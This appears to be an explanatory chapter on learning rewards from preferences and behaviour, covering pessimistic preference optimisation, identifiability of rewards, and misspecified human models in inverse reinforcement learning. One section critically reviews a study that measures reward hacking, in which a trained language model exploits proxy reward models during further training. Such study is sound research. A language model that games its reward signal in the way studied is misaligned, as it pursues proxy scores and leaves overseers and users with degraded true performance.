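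The proof applies only to problems with a finite list of prompts and answers, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of answers. It also gives a formula for the size of the ensemble, which comes to 27 members for one prompt with ten possible answers and 95 per cent confidence. The proof does not cover the experiments, because they used only a few members and generated text one token at a time with an approximation to the exact sampler.

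On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped. PEPO's win rate rose and stayed up. PEPO used an ensemble of three members for Llama and two for each of the 7-billion-parameter models. The table compares PEPO's best win rates with those of two earlier cautious methods.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
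|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Barla and colleagues also report good results with a model of 34 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence for pessimism than the variance-aware experiments provide, because average quality also improved. Adding more ensemble members eventually made the two smaller models worse, since each member learned from less data. All members start from the same language model, and separate parts of a preference dataset can share a bias, such as one towards longer answers.

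### Caution before further training

Developers sometimes train a language model on stored preferences first, then continue with a learned reward on fresh answers. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that a more conservative first stage makes reward hacking worse in the second. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by DPO with three values of κ. They then trained each version further on maths word problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. The true reward was the share of correct answers.

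The paper measures hacking by dividing the proxy and true rewards by their starting values, then adding up the gap between them over the times when it is positive. The total was 31.1 for κ = 0.31, 43.0 for κ = 1.00, and 145.8 for κ = 2.38.

Sahoo and colleagues tested only three values of κ. If κ had no effect, the three results would still fall in this order one time in six, yet the paper reports p < 0.05. It also gives no results from repeated runs. The penalty in the second stage was proportional to the κ used in the first, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage.

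The measure has its own problems. It ignores periods when the gap is negative, as it was for most of the training. By the paper's definition, a negative gap means that the true reward has grown more than the proxy, relative to where each began. In the run with the smallest κ, the gap reached about minus 3 million. If the model had answered no questions correctly at the start, the formula would divide by a tiny constant and produce a value like that. A large gap would then be little evidence of hacking.

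The proposed explanation is that conservative training makes the model's answers less varied, leaving it fewer ways to improve without exploiting the reward models. But the three versions had almost identical entropy, 0.81 to 0.82, and the paper's own proof implies that entropy rises with κ. The most conservative version's answers were also closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed slightly more about them.

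"Conservative" here means staying close to the starting model, not lowering the reward of uncertain answers. The second stage used the plain mean of the three reward models, so even a reliable result would not be evidence against the minimum rule or the variance penalty. Sahoo and colleagues recommend that a replication use five to eight values of κ, to test the shape of the curve, and at least three repeated runs.

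## What behaviour cannot reveal about the reward

More data improves a reward model trained on too few comparisons, but some doubt about θ would remain even if a robot knew exactly how likely its owner was to take each action in every situation. Several rewards may lead to the same behaviour, in which case her reward is not identifiable. The robot may also have a false model of how she turns her reward into behaviour, which is misspecification. Cautious planning protects a robot that knows it cannot tell two rewards apart, but it gives much less protection to a robot with a false model.

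### Rewards that fit equally well

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, so every behaviour is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a less trivial example. If a person always takes the same action in each state, any reward that is positive for those actions and zero for all others explains what she does. Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the best policy, and neither does adding a constant to the reward at every step if the task never ends.

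Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Choose any function h of the state, and add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Along a trajectory, the additions cancel:

[γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀).

Every trajectory from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

Suppose the robot's owner stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the study, and the episode ends after one step in the room. Rewards are not discounted, and β = 1. She might have either of these rewards:

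| Reward | Left door | Right door | Kitchen | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Likes the left door | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going left is worth 4 more than going right in both rows, so she goes left with probability 0.98 in each. Shaping the reward in the first row, with h = 4 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, gives the second. As long as the house doesn't change, the difference between the two rewards is harmless, because a robot that runs her errands will choose the same door under either one.

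Suppose a builder now swaps the two rooms. If the owner wants the kitchen, the robot should go right, but a robot that has learned the second reward still goes left and ends up in the study. Rawat and Rust note more generally that rewards that are equivalent under one transition rule can lead to different behaviour under another. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, but their bonus depends on the state the person actually reaches. After the swap, such a bonus would move with the kitchen to the right-hand door, whereas the second row attaches it to the left door. The dynamics can also differ without any building work, because a robot with wheels moves through the house differently from its owner.

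### What Boltzmann choice leaves open

A Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals more, because how often she makes each mistake indicates how much reward she loses by it. If her reward were zero everywhere, she would choose at random, so the robot can rule out a zero reward as soon as she shows a preference. The robot can also infer the reward's scale, because scaling up the reward makes her choices more consistent. But if the robot doesn't know β, it can learn only the product of β and the reward.

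Shaping remains. Cao and colleagues consider someone who maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, which is one way to derive Boltzmann choice. If her policy is π, they prove that the rewards that explain it are exactly those of the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. It is the value she expects from each state onwards, and her behaviour gives no information about it. One can see this by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state.

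Setting v to zero gives a reward equal to the logarithm of her choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that this trivial estimate fits any behaviour perfectly. In the hall it gives −0.02 for the left door and −4.02 for the right one, so it explains her choices as a liking for the left door.

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds a related limit for behaviour that changes by an exact Bayesian update. The change determines how strongly the new information favours one action over another in a given context, but not the baseline reward there, because adding the same amount to every action's reward in that context would fit the change equally well. Direct preference optimisation leaves a similar baseline undetermined for each prompt.

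### Watching her in another house

The robot can learn more by watching its owner after the building work. Let D be how much more she values the left door than the right one, and K how much more she values the kitchen than the study. Her choices in the old house show that D + K = 4. If she now goes right 98 per cent of the time, then D − K = −4, so D = 0 and K = 4, which means that she prefers the kitchen and does not care which door she uses.

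The robot still can't tell whether she prefers rooms to halls. Adding 7 to the reward for each room would change none of her choices, because every trip includes exactly one room. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to one added constant if the environments' transition rules or discount factors differ enough. They differ enough if two value functions, one for each environment, can produce the same shaping only when at least one of them is constant. This usually holds when there are many actions that lead to different places, because there is one equation for every pair of state and action but only two unknown values for every state.

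The environments also need to differ substantially. Suppose that, instead of fully swapping the rooms, the builder makes each door lead to its old room nine times in ten and to the other room otherwise. Her choices then reveal D + 0.8K. Subtracting this from D + K leaves 0.2K, so an error of 0.1 in the second measurement becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimate of K. With a full swap, the same error would change the estimate by only 0.05.

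The robot also has to know how the human discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a small test with two experts whose discount factors were unknown. For every pair of discount factors tried, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

A deadline can take the place of a second environment. A person with one step left considers only what that step and the final state are worth to her, while a person with ten steps left also considers where the next step will take her. Comparing their choices separates immediate rewards from future ones. Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed this case for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random ones. The result assumes that the reward doesn't change over time and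 that the robot knows the value of the final state. It also requires some variety in the person's routes. On a board where every move changes the colour of the square, adding the same amount to the reward of every white square never affects her choices, because all her paths visit white squares at the same times. In a deterministic environment, there is enough variety if she can stand still at the start and has one more step than she needs to reach the most distant state.

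### Filling the gap by assumption

Economists have the same difficulty because they often estimate rewards to predict behaviour under untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study that used the choices Danish car owners made under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars to predict the effects of lowering it. The researchers had little historical variation in the tax to learn from.

One common solution is to assume that the reward of one action in every state is known. These anchor actions supply the n missing numbers, so the robot or the economist can calculate all the other rewards. But the assumption can be wrong without the data showing it. In the house, someone might anchor the right door, the kitchen and the study at zero. The calculation then gives the left door a reward of 4, which fits the observed behaviour perfectly but fails when the rooms change places.

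Some predictions don't depend on the missing numbers. If somebody pays the owner 3 to use the right-hand door, she will still go left 73 per cent of the time under both rewards in the table, because the payment is the same under both and the doors lead where they did before. Rawat and Rust cite work on classes of such predictions. The robot therefore doesn't always need to identify θ, but it does need to know whether the rewards it can't tell apart would lead to different actions in the situation it is about to enter.

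### Wanting the best or choosing the worst

All of this assumes that the robot knows how its owner makes choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns her reward into behaviour, biases included. The robot observes only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose the owner always takes whichever door leads to the kitchen. Several combinations would explain this:

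| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| 4 for the kitchen, 0 for the study | Picks the best option |
| −4 for the kitchen, 0 for the study | Picks the worst option |
| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows her habits |
| 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the others | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

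If we don't know how a person plans, watching them in a rearranged house doesn't show whether they want the kitchen or hate it. When the kitchen moves to the right, someone who wants it and plans well goes right, and so does someone who hates it and always picks the worst option. For any planner p and reward function R, we can define an opposite planner that does with −R whatever p does with R. The opposite planner with −R therefore behaves the same as p with R in every possible environment.

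It is tempting to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Turning a pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two have almost the same complexity. The combinations without real preferences do even better. Any pair contains enough information to compute the policy π, so for some small constant c,

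K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c.

The planner that ignores the reward only has to encode the policy π, so its complexity is at most about K(π) + c, and no explanation of the behaviour can be much simpler.

A sensible account of a person is probably much more complex, because it has to specify the size of all her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their claim but present it as a conjecture. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. They exclude such languages by requiring that turning any pair into its opposite, or into one of the combinations without real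 preferences, adds at most c to its complexity. They leave the question of how small c must be to intuition.

They also cite a result on how much a robot could lose if it can't rule out any reward. The regret of a policy π under R, plus its regret under −R, is

[max V − V(π; R)] + [V(π; R) − min V] = max V − min V,

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies, with returns measured under R. The sum is the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of the two regrets is half of it or more. If the robot has to go to the kitchen or the study on its owner's behalf and knows only that one is worth 4 more than the other, the best it can guarantee is an expected regret of 2, by tossing a coin.

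### Assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set.

A weak assumption rules out much of the table. If people usually get more of their own reward than they would by acting at random, the owner can't be someone who picks the worst option, and her reward can't be zero. The fourth row remains possible because in it she does perfectly by her own reward. One could exclude it by also assuming that people care about what happens to them, not about repeating their own habits. These two assumptions still don't determine the size of each bias. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn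 biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as reported in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

Other kinds of evidence can help, but they need assumptions of their own:

- In some tasks the reward is fairly obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server wants to win the game, and uses this to infer what she believes about her serves. A robot could learn someone's planner from such tasks, but would have to assume that she plans the same way elsewhere.
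- The owner can state what she wants. Her answer is also behaviour, however, and someone who always picked the worst option would give the wrong answer too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values change with details such as the order of the questions.
- Many biases may be efficient uses of limited thinking time in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in principle a source of prior knowledge about planners, but it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they deny.

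The argument therefore shows that a robot needs assumptions about people before it can learn what they want, but not that those assumptions are hard to find. We can safely assume, for example, that most people walk into kitchens because they want something there. Cases where the robot's assumptions are nearly right are harder.

### A slightly wrong model

Hong and colleagues study how much a small error in the human model can change the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the ones the robot assumes, and the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the true θ and the robot's maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂.

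An adversarial construction shows that a small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and her reward is a^θ (1 − a)^(1−θ). If θ is near 0 she prefers low numbers, and if it is near 1 she prefers high ones. Suppose the robot sees her pick 0.9. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, its best estimate of θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ below 0.001 are in fact a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number within half a trillionth of 0.9. They still do this less than once in a thousand choices, so the KL divergence between the model and their real behaviour is only about 0.01. Yet a choice of 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0, so the robot's estimate is at the wrong end of the scale.

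Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, however small the divergence. The squared error can always exceed half the largest possible value. But the odd habit has to affect exactly the actions the robot observed, which they consider unlikely in practice.

They get a better result if the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Then, on average over sets of demonstrations,

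E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL].

With c = 0.5 and an average KL divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the error bound requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The condition means roughly that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The odd habit violates this condition, as does a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues found. They also assume that only one θ fits best. If two rewards produced identical behaviour, the log-probability would be flat between them, so c would be zero and there would be no bound.

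For specific biases, the guarantee can be too loose to use. One formula covers a person who discounts the future more heavily than the robot assumes. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true discount factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9, the formula guarantees only that the KL divergence is at most 50, which rules out almost nothing.

The experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred θ in all these tests. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a distant goal worth θ, with lava on the way. She either underestimated how often she would slip or paid too little attention to the future. In a spacecraft-landing game, θ was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilot either misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning.

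Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate all ten, treated it as the true human, and gave the robot a series of models between near-optimal play and this policy. The estimate of θ improved steadily as the model came closer to the imitation policy. This was probably an easy test, because the reward had only one unknown parameter and every model in the series was a mixture that included part of the true policy. A researcher who adds a new bias to a model cannot be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

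A small error in θ doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Hong and colleagues note that some environments would magnify a slight disagreement between two rewards, so they measure distances between parameters rather than the robot's performance.

### Mistakes that carry information

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational owner always takes the door to the kitchen, whether the kitchen is worth 1 more than the study or 4 more. A Boltzmann-rational owner takes it 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, so an observer can infer how much more she values the kitchen from how often she chooses it.

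*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that many other biases can also make behaviour more informative about the reward. In its driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

One study simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards, and gave the robot the correct model of the person. For seven of the eight, at least one setting produced 30-step demonstrations that taught the robot more than fully rational ones did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. Optimism about chance events did best. However, the comparison used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made learning harder, especially the extreme ones.

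The benefit depends on the robot having the right model. Suppose its owner values a café in the next street at 1 and a restaurant further away at either 0 or 5, with equal probability. She never looks beyond the next street, so she goes to the café in either case, and her choice reveals nothing about the restaurant's value to her. A robot that thinks she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 lowers the probability that she values the restaurant at 5 from 0.5 to 0.02. If she does value it at 5, the robot would have done better not to watch her. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a biased person as merely noisy could also be worse than keeping the prior. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise.

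### Options she never had

The robot can also be wrong about which options its owner was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that thinks she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

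The experiments covered five kinds of mistake in four simulated grid worlds with lava. The kinds differ in how the robot's assumed list of the person's options overlaps with her true list, and in whether the best option was available to her. Regret here is the return the robot loses compared with one that knows the true list, so it can be negative when a mistake increases the return.

| Robot's list | Best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
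|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Leaves out some and includes extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes extra options | No | 0.23 |
| Leaves out some and includes extra ones | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns one kind of mistake into the other. When the person would choose the same option from either list, swapping the lists turns any loss for the robot into an equal gain.

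The last row is much worse because the person's actual choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a person can take a path through 10 squares of lava or one through 12. Each square is worth −1 to her, so she chooses 10. The robot doesn't know about the longer path and thinks she could have crossed 10, 3 or no squares. It initially considers rewards of −1 and +1 per square equally likely, and assumes β = 1. If it used her real options, the probability it assigns to her disliking lava would rise to 0.88. With the wrong list, that probability falls to 0.00004, so the robot becomes almost certain that she likes lava.

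Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list, which makes the last kind of mistake less likely. Adding the path through 12 squares would give the robot an option worse than the one she chose. But a list can also be too long, as the robot's already was for the shopper. On these figures, a long list still looks like the lesser risk, although the researchers drew most of the lists at random, whereas real people overlook things for particular reasons.

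### People who are still learning

A person may not yet know her own reward. Someone new to films may watch several genres before she finds that she likes thrillers, and a recommendation system will misread her early choices if it assumes she already knew what she liked. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, examines what a robot can learn from such a person under two models of how she improves.

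In one model, a robot recommends films to a person and knows only that her average regret per choice shrinks to zero. It can do nearly as well as she does by always recommending the film she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most hers plus 1, because its loss at each step after the first equals her loss one step earlier. But it can't learn how much she likes the other films. If she ends up watching only thrillers, comedies may be almost as good to her or much worse. The paper proves that, for any method of estimating the rewards, there is a person whose average regret shrinks to zero but for whom the method's total error grows in proportion to time.

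In the other model, she makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on her current estimate of each reward, and these estimates approach the truth. She never stops making mistakes, so they remain informative. If she eventually picks thrillers, comedies and westerns 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time and β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio between each percentage and the next is about 1, so each genre is worth about 1 more to her than the next. The robot can average over her whole history, because the early choices, made with poor estimates, matter less and less.

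| What the robot tries to learn | Regret shrinks to zero | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| Her choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The size of each reward | Impossible | Possible |

The conjecture about the best action is probably about how fast the robot can learn which action is best. In the case without states, if the error in every reward is at most ε, the regret is at most 2ε, so learning the rewards already leads to good choices. Both models assume that the human improves, so neither covers someone who tries one thriller, dislikes it and never watches another, although she would have loved the rest.

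### Certainty about the wrong reward

A robot that can't identify the reward can still represent its uncertainty about it. If it starts with equal belief in the two rewards in the two-door house, observing a thousand trips to the kitchen leaves that belief unchanged, because both rewards predict every trip equally well. When the builder swaps the rooms, the best door depends on which reward is correct. A cautious planner can detect this conflict, and a robot that can ask questions has a reason to ask about it.

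A false model of the human removes this protection, because it leads the robot to give the true reward almost no probability. In the lava example, that probability has fallen to 0.00004. Suppose the robot can now cross ten squares of lava or none, and crossing is worth −10 under the true reward and +10 under the false one. A planner that averages over the worst 1 per cent of its belief values crossing at 9.9, because almost all of that 1 per cent is still the false reward, so it crosses. If it instead plans for the worst of 2,000 sampled rewards, the chance that the sample includes the true reward is about 8 per cent.

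A robot that planned for the worst reward its prior allows would stay out of the lava, but it would do so whatever the person demonstrated, so it would learn nothing from her. To learn from her demonstrations, it has to give less weight to rewards that fit them badly, and the false model determines which rewards those are.

The robot's uncertainty about the reward is not a reliable warning either. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, the mistakes that caused the most regret did not make the robot consistently overconfident or underconfident. One simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that avoided both the goal and the lava would have suited her better. The robot became less certain than it would have been if it had used her real options, and it still acted badly, with a regret of 0.67.

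If the robot assumes a lower β, its error grows more slowly. With β = 0.1, the same walk through the lava leaves the robot with a belief of 0.25 in the true reward, which is enough for a cautious planner to stay out. But each further walk cuts the odds of the true reward to about a third of their previous value, so the error still grows with repetition, as it did in the garden when the owner didn't know about the short path.

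The robot has to detect when its model fits badly. Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on a safe behaviour if the person does something that wasn't on its list. Bobu and colleagues' robot arm makes a similar check when it estimates β from a push. Neither check would reveal the robot's mistake about the shopper, because buying the flashy peanuts is exactly what the robot would expect from someone who likes flashy packets.
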